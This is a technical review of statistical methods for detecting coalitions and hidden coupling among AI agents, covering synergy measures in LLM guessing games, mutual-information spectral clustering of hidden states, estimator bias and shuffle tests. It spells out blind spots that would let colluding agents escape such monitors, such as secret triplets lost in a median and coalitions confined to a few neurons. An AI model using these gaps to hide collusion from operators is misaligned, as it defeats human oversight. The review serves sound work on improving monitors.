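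Riedl's analysis uses Xᵢ,ₜ for the deviation of agent i's guess in round t from an equal share of the target. The sum of these deviations is the group error Vₜ. Because the games are short, Riedl classed each number as high or low before applying three criteria.

Emergence capacity is about pairs. It starts from how well two agents' current guesses predict both of their guesses in the next round, and splits that information into four parts:

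$$I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t};\,X_{i,t+1},X_{j,t+1})=U_i+U_j+R_{ij}+S_{ij}$$

U is the information that only one agent provides, R is the redundant information, and S is the synergistic information, or synergy. The group's score is the median S over all pairs.

The practical criterion is about the group as a whole:

$$S_{\text{macro}}=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

The score is positive when the current group error predicts the next group error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even after adding up the information from each guess. If the agents duplicate one another, the sum counts the same information several times, so a negative score is inconclusive.

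Riedl calls the third criterion a coalition test. I₃ is the information that three agents' guesses jointly provide about the next group error, and G₃ is how much of it no pair among the three could provide:

$$G_3=I_3-\max(I_{12},I_{13},I_{23})$$

The name could mislead a reader who is looking for coalitions in the sense of tightly linked subgroups. The measure can describe a group as a whole, but it is not suited to finding a clique inside one, because the score is again a median, this time over all triplets. Ten agents form 120 triplets. If three of the agents had a secret arrangement, only one triplet would contain all three, and the median would hardly move.

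### What the shuffles and the results show

Estimates of information from short records tend to be too high, so Riedl compared each score with its value on shuffled data. A row shuffle reassigns each round's guesses among the agents. This preserves the round's total but leaves no agent with a consistent history, so the comparison shows whether it matters which agent made which guess.

A column shuffle rearranges the data in time. In the main text, Riedl describes it as a shift that preserves each agent's own behaviour but breaks the alignment between agents. The appendix instead describes reordering blocks of rounds while keeping the guesses within each round together. The difference matters for inferring a link between agents. Shifting each agent's record separately would destroy any match between agents, whether it came from a link or from shared feedback. Moving whole rounds keeps agents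 matched within each round and breaks only the order of the rounds. A score higher than those from the second kind of shuffle shows that the group's past helps to predict its future, which would be true of any group that responds to feedback.

The three prompts produced different patterns, but these did not form a simple ranking. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the true typical score were zero.

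| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ above zero | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Emergence capacity, three values per guess, time trend removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.99 |
| Emergence capacity, three values per guess, range-halving baseline removed | p = 0.999 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

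In the theory-of-mind groups, where guesses did predict the next group error, G₃ was around zero, so pairs of agents accounted for the pattern and triplets added nothing. The agents also differed more consistently from one another than under the other prompts. Their reasoning sometimes mentioned the other agents. In one case of tacit coordination, an agent chose 8 to cover the low end if another picked 9 or 10.

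Success rates did not differ significantly between prompts, so better prediction did not clearly make the groups better at the game. Riedl found that synergy and redundancy together predicted success (p = 0.014), but neither did alone.

The last two rows of the table show opposite results from the same games. In both, Riedl sorted guesses into three values instead of two. When he removed a straight-line time trend from each agent's guesses, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not. When he instead removed the behaviour of a simulated agent that mechanically halves the range, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy. Riedl prefers the second comparison because it removes what agents would do if each followed feedback independently, and he attributes the theory-of-mind groups' lack of synergy in the first to sparse data. His argument is reasonable,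 but the finding depends heavily on what one assumes uncoordinated agents would do.

The practical criterion would also be a poor alarm. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed it at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. The very small p-values come from pooling hundreds of groups, but an operator usually has only one group to judge.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, solved the game in 5.5% to 14% of runs, depending on the prompt. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved it in 51% to 75%. The measures did not closely track success. Gemini groups with personas did best, at 75%, but the pooled test of the practical criterion was not significant for Gemini (p = 0.66). Some Qwen3 agents got stuck trying to work out what the others were doing, so Riedl had to add a line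 telling them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once.

### Shared feedback as an explanation

All ten agents receive the sign of the group error after every round. The practical criterion uses a two-valued version of the group error to predict the group error in the next round. Agents that pay no attention to one another can therefore produce a positive score.

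Ten agents could each aim 3 below an equal share after "too high" and 3 above it after "too low", with each adding its own normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10. The group error would then change sign between rounds 83% of the time, so I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) would be 0.34 bits. A single agent's guess is mostly noise and provides only about 0.025 bits about the next group error, or 0.25 bits summed over all ten. The practical criterion is therefore about +0.09 bits. Shuffling the rounds would break up the alternation and lower the score, so with a long enough record these agents would pass the shuffle test too.

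The agents in Riedl's experiment had no private channel. Their only link was the shared feedback, which was a public rule of the game, and most versions of the test were still positive. A positive score does not show that agents have a private channel, that they model one another or that some of them have formed a subgroup. An investigator who applied the same measures to sellers that watch one price board should also expect mostly positive scores.

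The study gives better evidence about prompts, because Riedl assigned the three prompts at random and the differences between conditions are therefore effects of the wording. Riedl and Rosas credit the study with identifying a cause, on a scale that runs from detecting synergy to locating it, identifying its cause, and controlling and predicting it. It is less certain what the prompts changed. The third prompt may have led agents to forecast one another, or it may have led each agent to respond to feedback more steadily, in a way that happened to suit the group. The quoted reasoning supports the first reading, but a few quotations cannot show how common such reasoning was.

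Riedl wrote the original study, so he and Rosas are not independent critics, but the standards they propose are stricter than those behind many claims in this field. They ask researchers who report synergy to rule out shared cues, persistence over time and small-sample bias, and to state what each shuffle preserves and destroys. They add that synergy in observed data does not by itself justify a causal claim, and that complex joint behaviour can arise without an equally complex mechanism.

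A variation of the game could separate the explanations more directly. All ten agents would receive the same feedback, recorded from an earlier group, so their guesses would no longer affect it. They would still have a common input but no link to one another. If the scores stayed as high as before, the shared feedback would be enough to explain them. If the scores fell, the live loop between guesses and feedback would have contributed to them, and one could then open a secret channel between three of the agents to test whether any of the measures detected it.

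## Hidden-state statistics: grouping agents by mutual information

An operator that hosts the models can look for links in hidden states as well as in outputs. Researchers compare hidden states using two measures that are easy to confuse. Representational similarity measures how alike two networks encode the same inputs. Dependence measures whether one agent's state at a given moment helps predict the other's state at the same moment. Two copies of one model encode inputs identically whether or not they are linked, so evidence of coupling has to come from dependence.

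### Similarity and dependence

A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Suppose engineers show the same 200 trade reports to two purchasing agents and record each agent's hidden state after every report. They put the first agent's states in a matrix X, with one row per report, put the second agent's in Y, and subtract each column's average. Then

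$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when reports that agent 1 represents in similar ways are also ones that agent 2 represents in similar ways. Two copies of a model that run without randomness score exactly 1.

Now suppose the engineers give one copy reports about steel and the other unrelated reports about paper. The copies would still encode any given report identically, so they are as similar as before. But the first copy's state on Tuesday doesn't help predict the second's that day. Their mutual information is zero because the copies are unlinked and their inputs are independent.

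Two agents' hidden states can also have high mutual information but score low on CKA. This can happen when an agent reads agent 1's messages but runs on a different model, and so stores their content in a different form. Mutual information stays the same if you re-encode either agent's state by any reversible rule, as Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*.

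The two ideas are easy to mix up partly because the CKA formula accepts either kind of record. Its numerator comes from the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic designed to test whether two sets of variables are independent. If each row holds the agents' states on the same working day, rather than their responses to the same test report, CKA measures a form of dependence, although Kornblith and colleagues caution that the criterion doesn't estimate mutual information. What it means for two agents to be highly "aligned" therefore depends on what the rows were.

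Agents with no link between them often score high on similarity measures. Kornblith and colleagues matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the reported convergence between large models was a statistical artefact. But agreement about which inputs are close to one another remained after they corrected for this, even between image models and text models.

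The artefact arises because the scores don't fall to zero for unrelated data when the states have many dimensions and there are few samples. If two agents had unrelated states, each made up of 1,024 uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, their CKA over 200 samples would be about 0.84. Real hidden states vary in fewer directions, which lowers the figure, but a high score is still meaningful only when compared with a baseline.

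### From hidden states to groups

Berg and colleagues work with dependence. Their method turns recorded hidden states into a list of which agents belong together:

1. Record the hidden state of each of n agents on N occasions. An occasion may be a moment in time, one episode of a game or one prompt.
2. Estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of every pair of agents i and j. Enter it as M_ij in an n × n matrix M, with zeros on the diagonal.
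3. Treat M as a graph in which the agents are points and M_ij is the weight of the line between two of them. An agent's degree d_i is the total weight of its lines, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal.
4. Form the normalised Laplacian, with I as the identity matrix: 

$$L_{\text{sym}}=I-D^{-1/2}MD^{-1/2}$$

5. Find the eigenvector that belongs to the second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) This one, known as the Fiedler vector, gives each agent a number. Agents with a number of zero or more form group A, and agents with a negative number form group B.
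6. Repeat the procedure inside each group to find subgroups, or repeat all of it on successive time windows to follow changes.

The eigenvector locates a cheap place to cut the graph. Let cut(A,B) be the total weight of the lines between the two groups, and let vol(A) be the sum of the degrees of the agents in A. The normalised cut is

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)}+\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}$$

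Minimising the cut alone would often separate a single agent from the rest. Suppose eight purchasing agents form two groups of four, with a mutual information of 0.3 between agents in the same group and 0.1 between agents in different groups. Separating the groups cuts 16 lines with a total weight of 1.6, while removing one agent cuts seven lines with a total of 1.3. The normalised cut corrects this because a lone agent has little volume. It is lower for the two groups (0.62) than for the lone agent (1.14).

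Checking every division into two groups soon becomes impractical, since 12 agents can be divided in 2,047 ways and 50 agents in about 560 trillion. The eigenvector exactly solves an easier problem, in which each agent can be assigned any number instead of one of two labels. The signs of these numbers then serve as the labels, which usually gives a good division but not always the best one.

Berg and colleagues describe the result with two further quantities. The within/across ratio R is the average mutual information between agents in the same group, divided by the average between agents in different groups. Φ_spectral is the share of all pairwise mutual information that crosses the boundary:

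$$R=\frac{\bar M_{\text{in}}}{\bar M_{\text{out}}},\qquad \Phi_{\text{spectral}}=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}}$$

An R well above 1 and a low Φ_spectral suggest a real boundary. When R is close to 1, the graph is nearly uniform and the division means little. Berg and colleagues suggest that one stop dividing groups when a group becomes too small to interpret, R doesn't exceed a chosen threshold, or the division changes between runs or windows.

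When comparing windows, an investigator should look at which agents are grouped together rather than at their signs. Reversing every sign in an eigenvector gives an equally valid eigenvector, so all the agents may appear to swap sides when nothing has changed.

### A four-agent example

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share 0.6 nats of mutual information, agents 3 and 4 also share 0.6, and every other pair shares 0.2:

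$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6&0.2&0.2\\0.6&0&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0&0.6\\0.2&0.2&0.6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each agent's degree is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1, so the Laplacian is I − M. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.6. The eigenvector for 0.8 is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the first row of M by this vector gives 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, so M scales the vector by 0.2 and I − M scales it by 0.8. The signs put agents 1 and 2 in one group and agents 3 and 4 in the other.

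| Division | Cut | Normalised cut | R | Φ_spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 against 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 1 against 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3 against 2, 4 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first row shows the division the algorithm chooses. Here its normalised cut equals the second eigenvalue because the two groups mirror each other exactly. In less regular graphs, the eigenvalue is only a lower bound on the normalised cut.

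If all six pairs shared 0.3 nats instead, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4/3, 4/3 and 4/3. Any four numbers that sum to zero would then form an eigenvector for 4/3, and which one the software returned would depend on details such as rounding errors. R would be 1 for every division. Φ_spectral would be 0.67 for two agents against two and 0.5 for one against three, so its value would depend on an arbitrary division.

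### Where Φ_spectral comes from

Two of the three researchers had introduced Φ_spectral a few weeks earlier in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition* (Bailey and Schneider, 2026), published in *Entropy*. They wanted to measure how far a whole system resists division into parts, and they took the symbol Φ from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in which Φ is a causal measure. Calculating the theory's Φ requires knowing how the parts of a system would respond to interventions and comparing many ways of partitioning them, which is feasible only for very small systems.

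Φ_spectral uses only observed statistical dependence between pairs. Bailey and Schneider don't claim that it approximates the theory's Φ, and they say their results don't justify any threshold for consciousness. A high or low Φ_spectral in a group of AI agents is therefore not evidence about whether the group is conscious.

Bailey and Schneider's simulations of 50 agents show how the statistic can mislead. When the agents were uncoupled oscillators, Φ_spectral stayed at a moderate level instead of falling to zero. They attribute this to short windows, coarse measurement and chance alignments between the oscillators. The formula also contributes, because it divides by the total mutual information. If 50 agents are split into two equal groups and every pair has the same mutual information, Φ_spectral is 0.51, whether that shared value comes from slight noise or very strong coupling. When all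 the oscillators were perfectly synchronised, Φ_spectral fluctuated even though the relationship between them was constant, because many cuts were almost equally good. An investigator therefore needs to know how large the mutual information is as well as how it divides between groups.

### Estimating the mutual information

The mutual information was given in the example, but an investigator has to estimate it from a limited number of recordings. Berg and colleagues sort each neuron's activations into eight bins, count how often each combination of bins occurs, and compute the mutual information from the resulting frequencies. They can't do this for whole hidden states, since a state of 1,024 numbers with eight bins each has 8¹⁰²⁴ possible values. Instead they sample neurons from each agent, estimate the mutual information for every pairing of a neuron from one agent with a neuron from the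 other, and average the results. They used eight neurons per agent (64 pairings) for small game-playing networks and 32 per agent (1,024 pairings) for a language model.

The true value of this average can't exceed the mutual information between the agents' full states, because by the data-processing inequality two neurons can't share more information than the states that contain them. It may be far lower. Suppose ten of the 1,024 neurons in each agent carry one shared bit and the rest have nothing in common. About one pairing in 10,000 then links two neurons that carry the bit, so the average is about 0.0001 bits, although the agents share a full bit. The method would probably miss a coalition that affected only a few neurons.

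Estimation from limited data introduces an error in the other direction. With 64 combinations of bins and 200 recordings, each combination has about three recordings. Chance makes the counts uneven, and the formula treats the unevenness as dependence. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the error by writing mutual information in terms of entropy H, the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

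$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$$

A sample of n recordings underestimates the entropy of a variable with r possible values by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats. If Y has s possible values, the pair has rs, so the leading error in the mutual information is

$$-\frac{r-1}{2n}-\frac{s-1}{2n}+\frac{rs-1}{2n}=\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n}$$

With eight bins for each variable and 200 recordings, two independent neurons will appear to share about 0.12 nats (49/400) of mutual information. With 150 recordings, the figure is 0.16. Averaging over many pairings doesn't remove this bias because it affects all of them in the same direction.

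The bias pushes R towards 1. In the four-agent example, it raises 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.72 and 0.32, so R falls from 3 to 2.25. If the true values were a tenth as large, 0.06 and 0.02, the estimates would be 0.18 and 0.14, and R would be 1.3. An R close to 1 may therefore mean that there is no coalition, or that a real difference is small compared with the bias. Adding the same amount to every pair wouldn't change the division in this example, but random errors in the estimates are more likely to change it when the two values are this close.

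Shorter time windows increase the bias. By the same formula, it is about 0.5 nats for a window of 50 recordings, so an operator who wants to detect a change of allegiance quickly has to accept much poorer estimates.

The choice of bins matters too. Berg and colleagues used bins of equal width for the game-playing networks and bins with equal numbers of recordings for the language model. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* favours equal-count bins for roughly normal data, because equal-width bins leave few samples at the extremes. Equal-width bins can also make the bias differ between pairs of agents. If two neurons each use only three of their eight bins, the bias between them is about 0.01 nats rather than 0.12. Subtracting one constant from the whole matrix would then distort it.

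### Corrections and shuffled baselines

One remedy is to subtract the calculated bias from each estimate, which works when recordings are plentiful. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several such corrections on neural networks. In its best-sampled cases, the simple correction changed the estimates by 0.114 bits on average, less than they varied between training runs. In its worst-sampled cases, the average change was 3.739 bits, and some corrected values fell as low as −3.169 bits, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative. The more sophisticated corrections also failed in those cases, but they produced no impossible values to alert the user.

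Another remedy is a surrogate test, a comparison with shuffled data like Riedl's. An investigator shuffles the order of one agent's recordings and estimates the mutual information again. Neuroscientists do this with recordings from nerve cells. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* took the average mutual information across 100 shuffles as the bias and subtracted it. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* used the same approach and found that it slightly underestimates the mutual information when the true value is high. It is more accurate when the true value is low, as with a weak link between agents, which is when an investigator most needs the correction.

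Shuffling can also show whether R is higher than chance would produce. The algorithm chooses a division because it separates the agents well, so R tends to exceed 1 even for unrelated agents. If each estimate came from a single pair of neurons, with eight bins and 200 recordings, the best two-against-two division of four unrelated agents would typically have an R of about 1.2. Averaging over many neurons reduces the effect but doesn't abolish it. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem in studies that search many pairs of layers and report the highest similarity, and they recommend repeating the whole search on shuffled data. Here that means shuffling each agent's recordings separately, rebuilding the matrix, dividing the graph again and recording the new R. After K shuffles,

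$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with } R\ge R_{\text{observed}}\}}{K+1}$$

The smallest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 0.001. For 12 agents and 64 pairings of neurons per pair of agents, those shuffles require about 4.2 million estimates of mutual information. Each estimate takes little compute, but the total number grows with the square of the number of agents.

The test assumes that the occasions are interchangeable when the agents are unrelated. Successive moments in one conversation usually aren't, because each state resembles the one before it. If two unlinked agents both have slowly drifting states, they can look dependent, and a full shuffle removes the drift along with any link. Shuffling separate episodes or moving whole blocks of time is safer.

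Passing the test still doesn't rule out a common cause, because shuffling removes its effect too. An investigator could hold the common cause fixed by shuffling only among occasions with the same combination of inputs to the two agents. Each combination must then occur many times, and the agents' responses must involve some randomness, because states that never vary share no mutual information.

### Other estimators

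Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins by measuring distances between recordings and checking whether occasions that are close together for one agent are also close together for the other. They work well for a few variables but not for whole hidden states. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain why in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If each variable has a range A, and the finest detail in the joint distribution has size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K recordings, where K is the total number of variables. Even if A is only twice a, two agents with 32 hidden numbers each would need more than 2⁶⁴ recordings, or about 18 billion billion. Such methods often fail beyond about ten variables, so an investigator would first have to compress each state and might discard the shared information.

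A cheaper method assumes that the two agents' states are jointly Gaussian. It finds the combinations of neurons that correlate most strongly between the agents, calls their correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and calculates

$$I=-\tfrac12\sum_i\ln(1-\rho_i^2)$$

The formula can fail badly when the relationship isn't linear. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it failed when one of the variables was cubed. The formula also needs more recordings than neurons. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores reversible linear re-encoding, as this one does, gives the same result for any two states with at least as many neurons as recordings. With 1,024 neurons and 200 recordings, it would find perfect correlations between unrelated agents.

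Neural estimators train a network to distinguish pairs of states recorded on the same occasion from mismatched pairs. The better the network does, the more mutual information there must be. These estimators can handle states with many dimensions, but a network may memorise a small dataset and find dependence that isn't there. One popular version also can't produce an estimate above the logarithm of the number of examples in a training batch, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

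Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of synthetic 500-dimensional data, provided that a few underlying factors accounted for the dependence. Their procedure repeats the estimate on smaller subsets and extrapolates, which corrects the bias and flags results that don't stabilise. This requires a lot of computation. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, each of which needs its own network, and testing every pair with 999 shuffles would require about 66,000 more rounds of training.

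Foresti and colleagues compared estimators on synthetic data and images and found that no type was best in every case. If a binned estimate and one from a quite different method agreed, and both exceeded their shuffled baselines, the two together would therefore be better evidence than either alone.

### Limits of a pairwise, undirected graph

Because the graph compares agents two at a time, even with perfect estimates it misses dependence that appears only when three or more agents are considered together, as in an exclusive-or relation. It also doesn't show the direction of influence, because M_ij equals M_ji. If agent 1 sends instructions to agents 2, 3 and 4, which never contact one another, all four may still have high mutual information with one another because three follow the same leader. Four equal partners could produce the same graph. An operator who wanted to break up the group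 would need to know which case it was, since isolating agent 1 would be enough only in the first.

Bailey and Schneider suggest using transfer entropy to add direction, but its simplest form involves three variables instead of two. With eight bins per variable, there would be 512 combinations, and 200 recordings would leave most of them empty.

The algorithm also has to put every agent in one of two groups, even an agent that belongs to neither or works closely with both. If 12 agents form three equal groups, the first cut separates one group from the other two, and an investigator who stopped there would report a coalition of eight. A second cut can correct this, but the same procedure will also divide a group that has no real subgroups. Because the method always returns a membership list, the evidence that a coalition exists has to come from R, its shuffled baseline and whether the same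 division appears in new recordings.

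## Controlled tests of hidden-state measures

A test of whether mutual information between hidden states reveals coalitions requires a system whose groups the experimenter chose in advance. Berg and colleagues used two such systems: small networks that learn a coordination game, and a language model that reads about people who work in teams.

### Twelve agents in planted groups

The game has twelve agents, each a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Berg and colleagues divided them into three groups of four, and each group into two pairs. In every episode, an agent receives its own identity, a target shared with its whole group, and another target shared only with its partner. Each target has four possible values. The agent then picks one of four actions. Its reward grows with the share of its group that picked the group's most common action, and it earns a bonus of 0.5 if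 it and its partner picked the same action.

After 20,000 episodes, the researchers recorded hidden states over 150 episodes and ran the spectral algorithm on the estimated mutual information. They repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds. The algorithm's first cut makes two groups, but there were three planted groups, so they called a cut clean if it split none of them. Four of the five first cuts were clean, and the fifth misplaced one agent. When they cut again inside the resulting groups, they recovered all six pairs in every run.

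The perfect score on pairs rests on a lenient criterion, since a pair counted as recovered if both partners fell on the same side of the second cut, even if another pair was there too. The score is also hard to reconcile with the fifth run, in which the first cut had already separated the misplaced agent from its partner. Presumably the second stage started from the planted groups, not from the ones the algorithm had found.

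In a longer version of the game, agents 2 and 4 swapped groups at episode 10,000, and each took a new partner. Mean reward dipped briefly and then returned to its old level. For both agents, average mutual information with the new group rose above that with the old group, and the algorithm recovered the new groups and pairs in all five runs. Berg and colleagues conclude that their method can track a reorganisation that leaves no lasting trace in behaviour. But they measured behaviour by mean reward, which doesn't show which agents agree with each other. Comparing individual actions might also have revealed the swap, but they report no such comparison for this experiment.

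### What the shared targets explain

These agents exchange no information while they play. Each agent's input consists of its identity and its two targets, so it never sees what the others do, and its hidden state depends only on that input and its weights. The agents influenced one another only through their rewards during training. The mutual information between any two agents, conditional on the targets, is therefore zero, and any dependence between them comes from the targets as a common cause rather than from coupling.

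The targets also predict the pattern that the algorithm found. By the data-processing inequality, the hidden states of two unlinked agents can't share more information than their inputs do. If the targets are independent and all four values are equally likely, each target carries 2 bits. With U_i for agent i's input,

$$I(U_i;U_j)=\begin{cases}4\text{ bits}&\text{for partners}\\2\text{ bits}&\text{for group-mates in different pairs}\\0&\text{for agents in different groups}\end{cases}$$

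An agent's identity adds nothing because it never changes.

These are upper limits, and a network could discard the targets, but one with random weights would normally keep them. Each agent has only 16 possible inputs (four group targets times four pair targets), and 32 randomly weighted neurons will almost always respond to each with a different pattern. Before training, the full hidden states would then share exactly 4 bits between partners, 2 between other group-mates and 0 between agents in different groups. Berg and colleagues average over single neurons, which lowers the values, but their order would probably stay the same. The algorithm might therefore recover the groups and pairs from untrained agents.

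Under these rewards, an agent also has no need for the pair target, because when all four members of a group choose the same action, both pairs agree as well. Acting on the pair target would reduce the agent's reward, since the other pair in the group has a different target. By episode 5,000, all four members chose the same action more than 95% of the time, so the pair target can have had little influence on their actions. Yet every pair could be identified from the hidden states. The simplest explanation is that the pair target enters the hidden layer with the rest of the input and stays there unused.

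The swap result follows from the same fact. When agent 2 joined its new group, it stopped receiving its old group's target and began receiving its new group's. The limit on its mutual information with its old group-mates immediately fell to zero, while the limit with its new ones rose from zero to 2 bits, or 4 bits for its new partner. Mutual information should therefore reveal the new groups just as well in agents that stopped learning at episode 10,000.

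All this is inferred from the published design, not from a rerun. The experiment still has some value, because the estimator and the spectral cut recovered a known two-level structure from 150 recordings and a sample of eight neurons per agent. They could easily have failed, given the errors that so few recordings produce.

### The negative control

Berg and colleagues wanted to show that their method doesn't simply group agents that act alike, so they trained another twelve agents in three groups. Each group had an "oracle", a fixed random rule that turns eight numbers into one of four answers, and each agent learned on its own to imitate its group's oracle. On the same inputs, agents in the same group agreed 98.4% of the time.

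The researchers then gave every agent its own independent random inputs and recorded the hidden states. R, the ratio of mutual information within groups to that between groups, was 1.01, and the cut isolated none of the planted groups. They compared methods using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings of the same items are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. Two standard clustering methods scored 1.00 when applied to the agents' actions, so they found three groups among agents that had never had any contact. The spectral method scored 0.22 on the hidden states. Berg and colleagues conclude that a monitor of behaviour would have raised a false alarm and that their method suppresses it.

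But the two methods used different data. The actions came from shared inputs and the hidden states from independent ones. Independent inputs force the true mutual information to zero whatever the agents have learned, so it would have been zero for the agents' actions too. When Berg and colleagues gave all twelve agents the same inputs, the three groups reappeared in the hidden states, which they report as proof that the independent inputs are necessary. The choice of inputs, rather than the switch from actions to hidden states, therefore removed the false alarm.

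| | Common inputs during measurement | Independent inputs during measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained together | Groups recovered | Not reported, but the true value must be zero |
| Agents trained separately | Groups reappear | No groups, R = 1.01 |

Changing the inputs changes the result for the separately trained agents, and it would have to do the same for the others. How the agents learned makes no visible difference in either column. The experiments therefore distinguish agents that share inputs from agents that don't, but not coupled agents from similar ones, because neither set of agents was linked when the researchers measured it.

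Several tests could fill the gap, most of them cheap:

- Measure the twelve game-playing networks before any training. If the groups are already there, learning did not create them.
- Stop all learning at the moment of the swap and measure at once. If the new groups appear immediately, they come from the inputs.
- Measure both sets of agents under one protocol, first with common inputs and then with independent ones.
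- Give agents independent private inputs and a message channel that the experimenter can switch off. With the channel off, the true mutual information is zero. With it on, anything above the shuffled baseline must have come through the channel.

The last test matters most because it is the only one in which the agents are actually linked. It would also make better use of the independent inputs, which remove the common cause but leave any exchange of messages in place. An operator who can replay agents on unrelated tasks could therefore use such inputs to screen for coupling.

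### Four names in one prompt

The language-model experiments treat four names in a prompt as four agents, rather than using separate agents. Berg and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 596 million parameters, short prompts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and recorded the hidden state at each name halfway through the model's 28 layers. They ran each condition on 200 prompts and repeated it with five sets of prompts. The names changed roles at random, and either team could come first in the text.

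| What the prompts describe | Sets in which the cut matched the teams | R |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelled teams | 5 of 5 | 1.086 |
| One team of four | 1 of 5 matched a two-team split | 1.004 |
| Two teams implied by who works with whom | 5 of 5 | 1.075 |
| Four people who all interact equally | 0 of 5 matched a two-team split | 1.009 |
| Labels that contradict who works with whom | 5 of 5 matched the labels | 1.15 |
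| The same work pattern without labels | 5 of 5 matched the work pattern | 1.19 |

Later in the paper, R for the two labelled teams appears as 1.16 instead of 1.086. This may be a copying error, because 1.16 is also the R for a separate condition in which labels and interactions agree.

Both values are close to 1, yet the cut found the teams every time. Berg and colleagues also measure how cleanly the eigenvector separates the two teams, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the labelled teams score 0.94. This high score does not imply a large difference in mutual information. An eigenvector has a fixed length, so a small difference produces the same eigenvector as a large one if it is consistent enough. The researchers attribute their strong test statistics to low variation between sets of prompts, not to a large difference between pairs.

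Estimation error hides only a small part of the difference. The total mutual information for the labelled teams was 2.58, an average of 0.43 for each of the six pairs of names. If the unit is nats, the expected bias from using eight bins and 200 prompts is about 0.12 per pair, and subtracting it would raise R from 1.086 to about 1.12. The average for the single team of four was only 0.19 per pair, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent dependence in that team could be bias.

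The membership list shows how the agents are grouped, which total mutual information can't show. Across the three conditions that vary labels and interactions, the total stayed between 3.49 and 3.81, while the cut changed from Alice and Bob versus Carol and Dave to Alice and Carol versus Bob and Dave.

It is less clear what the cut tracks. In the prompts without labels that gave the highest R, Alice works with Carol while Bob and Dave each work alone. The algorithm had to assign Bob and Dave to some group and put them together, although they are not a coalition and share only the way the text describes them.

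The position of the names may also contribute. Qwen3-0.6B processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at a name depends only on the text up to that point. In a sentence such as "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob", team-mates' names stand close together, so they have more preceding text in common than names from different teams do, whichever team comes first. If the recordings come from each name's first mention, and the label sentence comes before the account of who works with whom, position might also help explain why labels override interactions.

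In another experiment, prompts described a reassignment of the teams, and the cut matched the new teams in all five sets. Berg and colleagues compare this to the swap in the game. But the model processes each prompt separately, so the result shows that the cut follows the text, not that the method would track agents that change sides as they work.

Berg and colleagues say that the experiment shows the method working on a language model's hidden states, but does not prove that a single model contains coalitions of agents. They tested only one small model, one layer, four names and templated prompts. They also note that labels may have to be removed from the text before a monitor can detect the underlying interactions. For now, they propose using the method to flag groups for closer inspection, not to detect collusion or intent.

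### Similar models cooperate better

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of language models that do interact, but it measured similarity instead of dependence. It covered all 276 pairs of 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including each model paired with itself. The researchers ran every model separately on the same texts, then computed CKA for each combination of layers in a pair and averaged the results. Scores ranged from 0.106, for two Gemma models of different sizes, to 0.92, for phi-4 paired with itself. Even identical models score below 1 because the average includes comparisons between different layers.

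Each pair played four games that reward cooperation:

- In word guessing, one model gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the word.
- In the public-goods game, players pay into a pot that grows by 30% and is then split equally.
- In divide-a-dollar, both players get what they ask for, but only if the two demands add up to no more than a dollar.
- In the Keynesian beauty contest, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess.

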